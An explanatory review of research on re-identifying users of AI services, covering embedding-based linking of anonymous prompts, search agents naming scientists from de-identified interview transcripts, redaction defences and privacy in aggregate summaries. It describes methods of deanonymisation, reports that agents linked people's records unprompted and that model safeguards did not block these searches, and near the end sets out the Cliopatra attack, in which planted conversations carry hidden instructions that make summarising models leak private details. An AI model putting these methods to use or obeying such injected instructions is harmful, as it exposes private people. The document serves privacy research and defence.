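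Embeddings clearly outperformed character patterns on the coding sessions. On WildChat the two were closer, and at low false acceptance rates the character patterns matched or slightly outperformed the embeddings when combined with a trained classifier. This roughly agrees with Patel and colleagues' findings, although they used a different embedding model and only opening prompts. When people move between subjects, their choice of words seems to identify them at least as well as the meaning of their prompts.

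In both collections, detection fell as the gap between the named histories and the anonymous conversations grew, but it stayed far above random guessing. Some of the fall may reflect changes in what people write about, and some may come from a different mix of known and unknown users at each setting. Adding more history did not reliably help and sometimes hurt, because older conversations brought in more candidate users to confuse with the right one. A researcher would probably reduce the risk more by taking a long break between using the named account and the proxy than by deleting only the oldest conversations.

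Pham and colleagues also let the attack return several candidates instead of one. This made almost no difference for coding users, because the right author was usually already ranked first for the conversations that passed the cut-off. It helped more for WildChat users, because the first guess was wrong more often. The researchers also tried having a language model re-order the candidates, but early attempts did no better than the simple methods. All of these attacks need a named history to compare with, unlike the agents in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which search the web for a name.

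### Grouping conversations without a name

If an anonymous researcher never had an account, the provider can still try to work out which anonymous conversations have the same author. Pham and colleagues tested several standard grouping methods and scored them with BCubed. For each conversation, precision is the share of its group that has the same author, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that are in the group. BCubed averages each over all conversations and combines the two averages into a score, F, between 0 and 1.

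Suppose a researcher has sent twelve anonymous conversations, and the program groups six of them with four from other people. For each of those six, the precision is 6 out of 10 and the recall is 6 out of 12. If every conversation had the same scores, F would be about 0.55. The best results were roughly 0.45 to 0.6 for coding sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 for WildChat. Simple baselines, such as putting every conversation in its own group or shuffling the groups at random, scored about 0.1 to 0.3.

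A group of this quality contains conversations from more than one person, so a reader could not safely assume that one person wrote them all. But if six of ten conversations describe the same unusual experiment, a reader with some knowledge of the field can set aside the four unrelated ones and combine the clues in the rest.

### Whether rewriting the prompts helps

Pham and colleagues also tested whether rewriting prompts before the proxy forwards them protects users from being identified. They set StyleRemix, a research tool that changes chosen features of a text's style, to rewrite every prompt in a formal style and the active voice, so that all users would sound alike. OpenAnonymity, an anonymous AI service, has a scrubber that replaces the names of people, employers, projects and places with placeholders and removes emoji, catchphrases and odd capitalisation.

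Neither tool made a meaningful difference to the share of users linked, probably mainly because both are designed to preserve what the user is asking, and the subject is much of what an embedding represents. A prompt about the folding of a rare enzyme is still about that enzyme after the author's jokes and employer are removed. The counting method also matters. One correct link is enough to count a user as linked, so a defence has to disguise every conversation that the user sends.

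The third defence, PromptEmbad, is Pham and colleagues' own design and targets the embedding model directly. Without changing the user's words, it adds a final message meant to make the model represent the conversation as being about something else, such as beekeeping. PromptEmbad disrupted grouping more than any other defence but hardly changed the share of users linked to their accounts. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who knew about it could look for the added message. Presumably the provider could then delete it.

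They also tried a rewriting method with a differential privacy guarantee, which replaces each word with a random draw from the words a language model considers plausible there. Even with settings so loose that the formal guarantee was very weak, the method ruined the prompts. A language model judged how much of the user's request survived and gave an average score of 1.63 out of 5, where 1 meant unusable. The attack still linked about 40 to 50 per cent of coding users at 10 per cent false acceptance. On the same scale, the scrubber scored about 4.8, and StyleRemix scored 4.5 on coding sessions and about 4.2 on general chat. PromptEmbad scored a perfect 5, but only because the judge was told to ignore anything added to the conversation, so the score does not measure whether the added message would spoil the model's answer.

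Patel and colleagues had more success with rewriting, at least against their own program. When a model fully paraphrased each test prompt, the share of correct first guesses fell from 64.2 to 42.9 per cent. Swapping up to 30 per cent of adjectives and adverbs for synonyms had almost no effect. They describe the full paraphrase as erasing the fingerprint, which seems too strong, since 42.9 per cent is still several hundred times better than chance. Paraphrasing will probably offer less protection against a provider that can embed whole conversations, because Patel's attack relied heavily on exact words and used only one short prompt at a time.

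### What the rates mean for one accusation

The probability that a proposed match is right depends on how many of the proxy's customers have an earlier account with the provider, so a detection rate of 60 per cent does not mean that a match is 60 per cent likely to be right.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a proxy and 200 of them have a named history with the provider. At 10 per cent detection, the attack links 20 of the 200 correctly. At 10 per cent false acceptance, it also links 80 of the other 800 to accounts that aren't theirs, so only 20 of its 100 links are correct, a precision of 20 per cent. With 60 per cent detection, as for the coding users, it links 120 people correctly and still makes 80 false links, so the precision is 60 per cent. Precision would be considerably higher if more of the proxy's customers were known users.

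| Known and unknown users | False links | Correct links at 10% detection | Highest precision | Correct links at 60% detection | Highest precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 and 800 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 120 | 60% |
| 500 and 500 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 300 | 86% |
| 800 and 200 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 480 | 96% |

These precisions are upper limits because neither of the two rates counts cases where the attack correctly recognises that a user is in its records but chooses the wrong account. Such errors were apparently common on WildChat, where the first guess was so often wrong, so the real precision for general chat users would be lower than the table shows, perhaps much lower.

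Nobody outside the companies knows which row is most realistic. The last row seems plausible to me for researchers using a large provider, since most people who care enough about AI services to pay for a proxy have probably used the large ones before.

The provider could also open each matched account and check whether its projects, dates and collaborators agree with the anonymous prompts. A list in which one name in five is right is a good starting point for such a check. Without the check, each false match attributes someone else's questions to a customer.

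A stricter cut-off would also help the provider. At 1 per cent false acceptance, the 800 strangers in the first row would produce only eight false links, so the provider would need to link eight of the 200 known users correctly (4 per cent) for half of its links to be right.

### How far the results carry

The coding result comes from a small and unusual group. Baumann and colleagues note that the developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to log their sessions publicly, and that the results may not hold for other users of coding agents. SWE-chat is now about three times the size of the release the benchmark used, so a repeat of the test could include many more people.

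WildChat has more users but worse labels, because a network address does not reliably identify one person. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Pham and colleagues argue that splitting one person into several users can only lower the measured success, because the attack gets no credit for linking them. They are right about splitting, but addresses can also merge people. If two colleagues share an office connection and use the same browser, the benchmark treats them as one user and counts a link between them as correct. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks from the full WildChat collection. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total.

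Hicke and Tomlinson also found that, from about September 2024, much of WildChat consists of automated requests that reuse one template for jobs such as translation. Pham and colleagues drew their conversations from roughly this period. They deleted exact copies and most conversations that began or ended with the same 50 characters, which should have removed most of these requests. Requests whose templates vary at both ends could have remained, and they would be easy to link to a user.

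Few of these users were doing research. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of English conversations from an earlier release and found that 61.9 per cent involved assistance or creative writing, 6.7 per cent coding and 6.1 per cent mathematics.

The experiments also do not separate subject from style. An embedding attack may recognise developers by how they phrase instructions or by the project they are working on. A correct match is useful to a provider either way, but if the matches depend mostly on subject, researchers would protect themselves better by changing projects than by changing their prose. In that case, five members of one laboratory who all ask about the same dataset would also be harder to tell apart than five developers with unrelated projects. A test could separate the two effects by comparing each person's named history from one project with their anonymous conversations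 from another.

The largest gap is scale, since the benchmark had at most 25,357 candidate users and a large provider has hundreds of millions. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 3.3 bits to the information needed to single one out, and more users will resemble the target by chance. In the experiments of Patel and colleagues, the accuracy of the word-counting method fell from 76.9 per cent with 100 users to 62.3 per cent with 1,034. Narayanan and colleagues still got over 20 per cent right among 100,000 blogs, with more text from each author. Going from 100,000 to 100 million candidates takes about ten more bits, which a short request to fix a spreadsheet is unlikely to supply, though months of questions about one rare enzyme might well do so.

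## Experiments that name scientists from de-identified transcripts

If a researcher has never had an account with a provider, the provider has no named history to compare with an anonymous log. But most researchers have a public record of papers, theses and staff pages, which someone reading the log can search instead. During 2026, several teams tested how well language models do this by giving de-identified transcripts to search agents, which are models that choose their own web searches, read the results and decide what to look for next.

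### From clues to a name

Suppose an unsigned transcript mentions a doctoral project on seaweed, an unusual microscope technique and a finishing date in 2024. The agent first extracts these clues, then searches journal articles, university pages and professional profiles for people who fit some of them. It compares each candidate with the transcript and notes which details agree and which conflict. It would rule out a biologist who used the technique on seaweed but retired in 2019. Finally, it rates its confidence in the best remaining candidate and can return no name if the rating is low.

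A skilled investigator would use the same clues but would need hours. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, spent less than 50 US cents and about four minutes on each transcript. The agents in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a study led by researchers at ETH Zurich, cost between one and four dollars per person. The models' safeguards did not prevent these experiments, because searching for papers and comparing descriptions look like ordinary research.

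### Anthropic's interviews with scientists

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but the interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output.

Li tried to find those projects in the published literature. A model first identified 24 interviews that seemed to discuss at least one specific published work, such as a paper or dissertation. An agent then searched for publications that fitted each interview, listed what agreed and what didn't, and rated each candidate on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". Li repeated the search until no new candidates got the top rating.

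Seven interviews had a candidate with the top rating. Li compared these interviews with the publications and accepted six, because the methods, results, dates and make-up of the research team all matched. The project in the seventh was probably still under review. The agent had found earlier papers with many of the same authors, so anyone who repeats the search after the project is published will probably find it.

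Matching an interview to a paper may still leave several possible authors. Some of the six works were theses, which have one author and therefore name the interviewee, but Li doesn't say how many. The 25 per cent rate (six of 24) therefore measures how often publications were found, and the rate for naming people could be lower. It also applies only to interviews that a model had selected as promising. Six is about 5 per cent of all 125 scientists, but Li did not search for the other 101.

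Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it withdraw or hide the interviews and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

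Participants may still have expected that nobody would learn their names. Li notes that the AI interviewer told people in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Some scientists admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might break a journal's or employer's rules. Anthropic's reply also matters to people who rely on a provider to remove names from their logs, because Anthropic removed the names here and did not regard that as protection.

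Three other teams searched the same collection. One, from ETH Zurich, ran its agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them. The team judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because the person's academic profile contradicted the interview. That is a precision of 82 per cent, but with only 11 names the true figure could plausibly be between about 50 and 95 per cent.

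Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, accepted six matches among the scientists. In one, the interviewee had described their approach to research in nearly the same words as their public profile. The team couldn't tell whether its six scientists were the same people as Li's, because neither study reveals names.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used an agent to try to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews. The first round gave confident answers for 124 interviews, of which 61 named a person, 60 found only Anthropic's dataset, and three found an organisation. A second attempt at the 60 produced 11 more names. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each of the 72 interviews with a named person, and accepted a match if the same person came up at least three times, with high confidence at least twice. A different kind of search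 added one more match, bringing the total to 43, or 3.4 per cent of the collection. The share was higher among scientists than in the other groups.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | Reason for accepting a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work | 6 | Li compared the transcript with the publication |
| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | The team found no contradiction with the person's profile |
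| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Several clues agreed with public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same name came up in repeated searches |

No team confirmed its matches with the interviewees, so the error rates are unknown. Repeating a search removes names that came up by chance, but an agent could mistake a scientist for a better-known colleague with the same specialism every time. Comparing a transcript with a publication in detail is a better check. When the methods, results and dates of a project all agree with a thesis, it is hard to think of another explanation, and most of Li's six matches are probably right.

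### Tests with known answers

The ETH Zurich team found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. Their identities were known, so the team could count errors. A model summarised what each person had written on Hacker News, and the team removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and similar identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 per cent recall) and gave 25 wrong names (90 per cent precision).

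These people were easier to find than most anonymous users, as the team acknowledges. They had chosen to connect their accounts to their real names, and the summaries kept their employers, universities, cities and interests. The summaries also kept colleagues' names, which most de-identification software would try to remove.

Two smaller tests suggest that academics are easier to identify than other people. The team found 25 people who posted in academic communities on Reddit and whose usernames revealed their real names. With the names removed, the agent identified 13 of them and gave five wrong names. Of 36 people who had discussed software careers on Reddit, it identified nine and gave one wrong name. The academics' summaries still included their research interests, while the team suggests that many of the career posts were about generic software topics and mentioned no particular employer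 or project.

Wen and Li found similar results in a larger test of 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their real names and linked to a website. A language model used details from those pages to write a made-up interview for each person, without stating names or employers. The five best of 15 model settings identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Averaged over all 15 settings, the models correctly named 51 per cent of the 74 professors with high confidence, but only 6 per cent of the 45 actors. One setting named 61 of the professors and made no high-confidence mistakes. Wen and Li attribute the difference between professors and actors to professors' public records, since an employer, a research area and a list of publications together usually fit one person, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast.

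The 48 per cent success rate is much higher than would be expected for ordinary transcripts. Every person in the test had a public web page, and the model wrote the interviews from those pages, so most of the clues could be found by searching. People in real interviews also mention things that appear nowhere online.

Wen and Li also switched off web search for some models. Three models that anyone can download still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people, using only what they had learned in training. So even if a provider blocked web access for staff who work with de-identified logs, those staff could still use such a model to identify well-known researchers.

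In this test, the agents' confidence ratings helped separate correct names from wrong ones. In the six best settings, 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those rated "high" or "very high". Someone with thousands of transcripts could get a fairly reliable list by keeping only the confident answers, without checking any of them. The ratings seem to have been less reliable on the real interviews, where only 42 of the 72 confidently named people passed the repeated searches. That search used a different model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

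### How success changes with more candidates

An agent that searches the whole web has no fixed list of candidates, so tests with one can't measure how much harder the task becomes as the list grows. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports a second Hacker News test to measure this, starting from the named person. The team took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners' accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. A company would face the same task if it knew an outside auditor's name and wanted to find the auditor's pseudonymous account among its customers.

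The attack summarises each account, turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile. A language model picks the best match or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the choice and gives it a confidence score. At 90 per cent precision, the attack found about 54 per cent of the people. Embeddings alone found 26 per cent, and a version of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1 per cent.

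The difference grew when the team required 99 per cent precision. Embeddings alone found 4.4 per cent of the people and the full attack found 45.1 per cent, although the paper's analysis of different pool sizes gives 33.0 per cent for the same 89,000 accounts. Embeddings make similar accounts easy to find, but reading two profiles closely is a much better way to decide whether they belong to the same person.

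The table gives the share of people found at 90 per cent precision as the number of candidate accounts grows. The last two rows are the team's projections.

| Candidate accounts | Full attack | Embeddings alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27% | 0% |

The projections extend a straight line fitted to the measured results, in which each tenfold increase in candidates lowers the full attack's success rate by about nine percentage points. The largest pool the team tested had 89,000 accounts, so the figure for 100 million assumes that the trend holds for a pool about a thousand times larger, and it could easily be far off. The measured results are more reliable, and they show that a much longer list of candidates gives only modest protection to people who reveal as much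 about themselves as these users did.

Two tests on Reddit show how much identification depends on what people reveal. In the first, the team separated the posts that 9,781 film fans had made in a large film community from those they had made in several smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets using only opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of the people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In the second test, the team split people's comments into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them and at least 100 comments per person on either side. It looked for 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates and matched about a third of the 5,000 at 99 per cent precision. Leaving an old account and opening a new one a year later would not have protected the matched users if they kept writing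 about the same things.

In all of these results, every person the attack looked for was somewhere in the pool. In practice many would not be, which lowers precision, as in the earlier example of a proxy's customers. The paper gives a formula for this:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sought people who are in the pool. The attack correctly identifies a share R of these people and matches a share M to someone else. It proposes a match for a share F of the sought people who are not in the pool.

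From this formula the team concludes that a simpler version of its attack would still find 9 per cent of the people in the pool, at 90 per cent precision, even if only one in 10,000 of those sought were there. This claim is doubtful, because that precision would require F to be about one in a million, and the team tested only 5,000 absent people. Presumably it saw no false matches among them at the strictest cut-off. But that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 5,000, at which fewer than 2 per cent of the proposed names would be right. If half of the people sought were in the pool, however, more than 99 per cent of the names would be right even at that error rate.

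### ChatGPT sessions from one group

Ko and colleagues tested their agent on ordinary ChatGPT sessions, which are much closer to a provider's logs than interviews are. They had 1,916 sessions from an internal group with at most 12 possible users, and no record of who wrote which. A language model selected 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy and left out those mainly about debugging code or correcting grammar. The team replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders and gave all 30 conversations to an agent with web search.

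The agent named one person, who did belong to the group. It used mentions of a location and an institution to find a broad set of people, the person's role and research topic to narrow this to a particular group or field, and clues about publications to reach a few candidates. It then compared dated events in the chats with the candidates' public careers, and only one person fitted. For most of the other conversations, it could only partly narrow the set of candidates.

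This is the most direct evidence about working logs, but it is a single case. An agent searching the whole web would almost never find a member of such a small group by luck, so the conversations must have led it there. The evidence that it found the right member is weaker. The team knew who belonged to the group but not who had written each session, so the agent may have combined clues from two colleagues who worked on related topics. The agent named one of the 12 members, or about 8 per cent, but this is not a success rate because nobody knows how many of the 12 wrote any of the selected conversations.

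The team also examined the search records that AOL released in 2006. After removing histories in which people seemed to have searched for their own names, it chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. For ten of the 40, an agent found a person whose public records fit the history. That is a high share, but the team had picked these histories because they looked promising.

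Agents can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues made pairs of small tables with ten records each, one with names and one without, and put exactly one person in both. They then asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's two records in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the kind of clue, while GPT-5 did so in none to five. An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's average linking rate from 77 to 7 per cent and made it slightly worse at the task. Conversation logs are much messier than these tables, but an analyst who asks an agent to summarise de-identified logs could still receive a name they didn't ask for.

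An instruction not to identify anyone may also keep an agent from reporting a name without keeping it from finding one. When Wen and Li gave their agents such an instruction, the average success rate fell from 75 to 22 per cent on a sample of 143 transcripts. But in 37 per cent of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the name was already in its search results. If a provider stored those results, its staff could find the name there.

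### What redaction and rewriting remove

Most organisations de-identify text with software that looks for names, email addresses, dates and similar items. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this approach and several stronger methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews. They chose interviews that an earlier search had already linked to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three search agents then tried to re-identify the speakers from the altered text.

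Their own method, AURA, starts with an attack in which an agent tries to identify the speaker. A model then uses the agent's evidence to list the kinds of detail that exposed the person, such as research area or career stage. AURA masks the passages containing those details, writes several vaguer replacements, and keeps the version that reveals least about the speaker. To measure how much useful content each method preserved, the team paired facts about the interviewee, such as their occupation, with facts about how they use AI, and counted how many of 4,758 pairs a model could still recover from the altered text.

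| Method | Identified by the three agents, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio, Microsoft's tool for removing names and similar items | 26, 27 and 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23, 24 and 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11, 12 and 18 | 87% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10, 11 and 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with a list of details made for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72–76% |
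| Word replacement with strict differential privacy | 0, 0 and 0 | 0% |

After names were removed, every agent could still identify about half or more of these people; the lowest result was 26 of 53. A single rewrite protected people less when its instructions were detailed than when they were brief, probably because the detailed instructions told the model to keep most of the text as it was. The strict version of differential privacy protected everyone by destroying the text, much as word replacement did in the tests on prompts.

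AURA did best among the methods that left a readable interview, but an agent had already identified all 53 speakers, so the figures describe an unusually exposed group. Searches also vary from run to run, and a fresh search would probably have missed some of the 53 even with the text unchanged. The drop from 53 may therefore overstate what each method achieved. AURA has no formal guarantee, and a better model or a new publication could expose someone it protects today.

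The measure of useful content also suits the purpose of these interviews, which was to learn how people use AI. In a made-up example from the paper, a scientist works on detecting weak environmental fields with tabletop interferometry, which uses light to measure tiny changes. AURA changes this to studying noise from environmental vibrations on sensitive equipment. The new description would still be useful to a sociologist, but not to a physicist. A provider that wanted to learn what scientists need from its models would lose much of that information.

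Wen and Li got similar results on their 143 made-up interviews, in each of which at least one of 12 model settings had already identified the speaker. Presidio reduced the average success rate from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one setting still identified the speaker in 85 per cent of the interviews. It changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, because descriptions of a job, a project or a length of time contain few names to remove. Wen and Li then trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to recognise the passages that agents had relied on. Deleting those passages removed 2.6 per cent of the characters and reduced the average success rate to 35 per cent.

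Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, averaging 34 per cent. Several models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and still gave the right name. Changing a few facts in a log may therefore not be enough to prevent identification if the rest still describes one person. False details can also lead an agent to name the wrong person, who is then blamed for the text.

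Zaman and Garimella used a model to flag messages that stated the user's age, gender, religion or similar facts in the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people. They removed those messages, then asked the same model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. It found the right country for 95 per cent of users in India, 81 per cent in Brazil, 75 per cent in Nigeria and 53 per cent in Pakistan. For many users, the first 5 per cent of the history was enough to determine both country and gender. It is unclear from the paper whether the team also removed place names, so some of the success with countries may come from mentions of cities.

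The model was much less impressive on gender and age. It got about 76 per cent of genders right, but always guessing "male" would have scored 66 per cent with these users. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. When it misidentified Nigerian and Pakistani users, it often labelled them American or British, because it associated fluent English and technical skill with those countries.

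Even correct answers about country and gender don't identify anyone, because they supply only about five of the 23 bits needed to single out one researcher among ten million. Wrong answers matter more for a search, because a reader who trusted the model might look for a female engineer in Lahore among men in California and miss her.

### How working logs differ from interviews

Anthropic's interviewer began by asking people about their work, and Wen and Li found that agents took many of their search terms from the first answer. Working logs rarely include such a summary of a person's work. A session may start with an error message and end when the program runs, so a reader may have to go through dozens of sessions to learn what the project is about.

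In other ways, a log reveals more than an interview. A pseudonymous account can link hundreds of conversations, while an interview is only one. The interviewees described their projects in general terms, but a log can contain the draft of a paper, which a reader can match to the published version without an agent. The interviewees were also advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. People who work alone with an assistant have less reason to be careful, and the assistant, like Anthropic's interviewer, may ask follow-up questions that draw out more.

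The interview studies also favoured finished work. Li searched only for scientists who seemed to have published something, so the answer was often already online. Much of a research log concerns unpublished projects, so a search might succeed only once the paper appears.

A better experiment would use working sessions from researchers who agree to let a team try to identify them, including students and others with few publications. It would keep the debugging sessions that Ko and colleagues left out, since code in a log can later turn up in a public project. The team could run the same search when the sessions end and again after the papers appear. The researchers could then say which names were right and supply the correct name where the agent gave none.

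## What aggregate usage data can still reveal

Providers seldom publish real conversations, but they do publish aggregate usage data, and their staff use similar summaries to learn what customers do. Some research specialities have fewer than a hundred members, so a colleague who reads a summary of what twelve of them do may know who they are.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Clio starts with a sample of conversations, which numbered one million in the main study. A small, cheap model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.

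Clio then turns each answer into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into clusters using k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. More centres give smaller, more specific clusters. Anthropic keeps the number of centres secret because spammers could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic they can send without forming their own cluster.

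Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model then reads 50 answers from inside each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2. A rating of 3 means the description might narrow the possible people to a few thousand.

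The model that writes the cluster descriptions has two conflicting instructions. It must leave out private information, but it must also say what distinguishes each cluster from its neighbours. For a group of scientists, that is usually the problem they work on, so the descriptions can be fairly specific. One lower-level cluster is called "Explain and analyze cancer immunology research and treatments".

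Whether a cluster title can expose someone therefore depends on the minimum cluster size, for which Tamkin and colleagues give no figure. Willison quotes an Anthropic video that describes the goal as at least 1,000 users per cluster. Thousands of people probably ask about cancer immunology, so a cluster with that title exposes nobody. The accounts in a cluster of 50 could all belong to people in a single speciality.

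### Testing Clio's privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by having a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations were rated 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. That share fell to about 1.5 per cent after the first summary and to zero in the final cluster descriptions, almost all of which got the top rating.

The result depends on the model that did the rating. It was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, but Tamkin and colleagues had made the private examples by inserting invented personal details into harmless descriptions. A model can be good at spotting an inserted name or address and still miss that only one laboratory studies a certain enzyme. The result also comes from few clusters. If each held about 100 conversations, the size the paper assumes when it estimates costs, 5,000 conversations would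 form about 50 clusters. Finding no failures among 50 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote the questions and received descriptions and counts, but no conversations. Anthropic's staff read every description before passing it on, and the company later published the results for anyone to use.

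Before publication, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a failure, since the link did not point to a person or small group, but the company plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

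This is better evidence than the 2024 test, because people were actively trying to break the protection. Anthropic's rules for the audit also counted it as a harm to expose facts about small groups and organisations, such as a recognisable company's unannounced product plans. A laboratory's unannounced research would presumably count too. But privacy specialists, even with an AI model's help, are poorly placed to notice that a description fits only one laboratory in a field they don't know, though a rival in that field might see it at once.

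### Fixed categories at OpenAI

For OpenAI's main public study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and took one message from each. They left out users under 18, deleted conversations, and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details. Five classifier models then assigned each message categories from fixed lists instead of describing it in free text. Nobody on the research team saw the messages.

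Fixed categories protect specialists well. OpenAI has no category for deep-sea enzymes, so a question about them adds one to a broad count such as "Seeking Information". Clio's free-text descriptions can reveal unexpected uses, including a small group's. However, some of OpenAI's category lists are long. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) note in *CLIOPATRA* that one classifier has up to 333 labels, and argue that a rare combination of labels could make a conversation easy to pick out.

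The study also compared what people in different occupations ask. For a sample of about 130,000 users, it related message categories to employment and education categories drawn from public data. The team did this in a data clean room, a protected system that lets analysts see only totals, and reported no group of fewer than 100 users. A person or program presumably still had to match accounts with public information about people's careers to produce those totals.

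### How a summary can expose a small group

Suppose that 80 people in twelve laboratories study one family of enzymes, and that a provider requires at least 50 accounts per cluster. If all 80 appear in the data, they can form their own cluster. Its title might be "Adapt enzyme X to work at low temperature", and everyone in the field would know which twelve laboratories it could describe. A minimum of 1,000 users would prevent this, because k-means would have to combine the enzyme questions with those of neighbouring fields to form a large enough cluster.

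Sampling also helps. If each of the 80 people holds 100 conversations in a month and the provider samples one conversation in a thousand, only about eight enter the study. But Clio can also filter the data before it forms clusters. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a model to select conversations about politics and voting. An analyst could select everything about enzymes in the same way, from a much larger sample, and the clusters would then divide the field by problem and method.

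Minimum group sizes also fail when a reader can subtract one report from another. If a provider publishes a count of users in a subfield who asked about a new imaging technique, and later publishes the same count excluding Denmark, the difference is the number of Danish users, even if that number is below the minimum.

| Report | Users | Users who asked about the technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole world | 112 | 30 |
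| Everywhere except Denmark | 105 | 23 |
| Difference | 7 | 7 |

Both reports meet a minimum of 100 users, but the difference between them describes only seven people, all of whom asked about the technique. If Denmark has only one laboratory in the subfield, a reader who knows that learns what the whole laboratory is working on, without needing to know which account belongs to whom.

A single report can reveal a count that the provider has hidden. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium frustration. The provider has hidden the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic regards such a recovered count as harmful only if it leads to facts about an identifiable person or group.

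Subtracting one Anthropic study from another is much less useful, because each draws its own random sample from its own period. If the two Danish reports came from different samples, a difference of seven users could easily be due to chance. Anthropic acknowledges it would have to reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed the same users over time. Exact counts of all users, such as those on an internal dashboard, lack the protection that sampling provides.

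In both the enzyme and the Danish examples, the reader completes the identification with a fact they already know. Removing details from a summary can't fully prevent this, because researchers learn a lot about one another by hearing talks, reviewing grant applications and noticing who has bought which instrument. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that aggregated data could reveal sensitive information about a community without revealing anything specific to one person, though they consider this unlikely.

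### Cliopatra, an attack with planted conversations

An outsider can also try to change what a summary contains. In an attack that Annamalai and colleagues call Cliopatra, the attacker already knows a little about the target and wants to learn something the target told the AI. The attacker opens accounts and holds conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The attacker's conversations also contain hidden instructions that make the summarising models include private details they would otherwise leave out.

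The minimum cluster size then helps the attacker. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49. These are too few to publish on their own, so if the cluster appears, it probably includes the target's conversation.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They mixed each of 100 invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the person's disease from a list of 47. Without Clio's summaries, a language model guessed the disease correctly 22 per cent of the time. The table shows results for four copies of Clio, each running on different models.

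| Models running Clio | Disease found, guessing when unsure | Targets with an answer when guessing was not allowed | Answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
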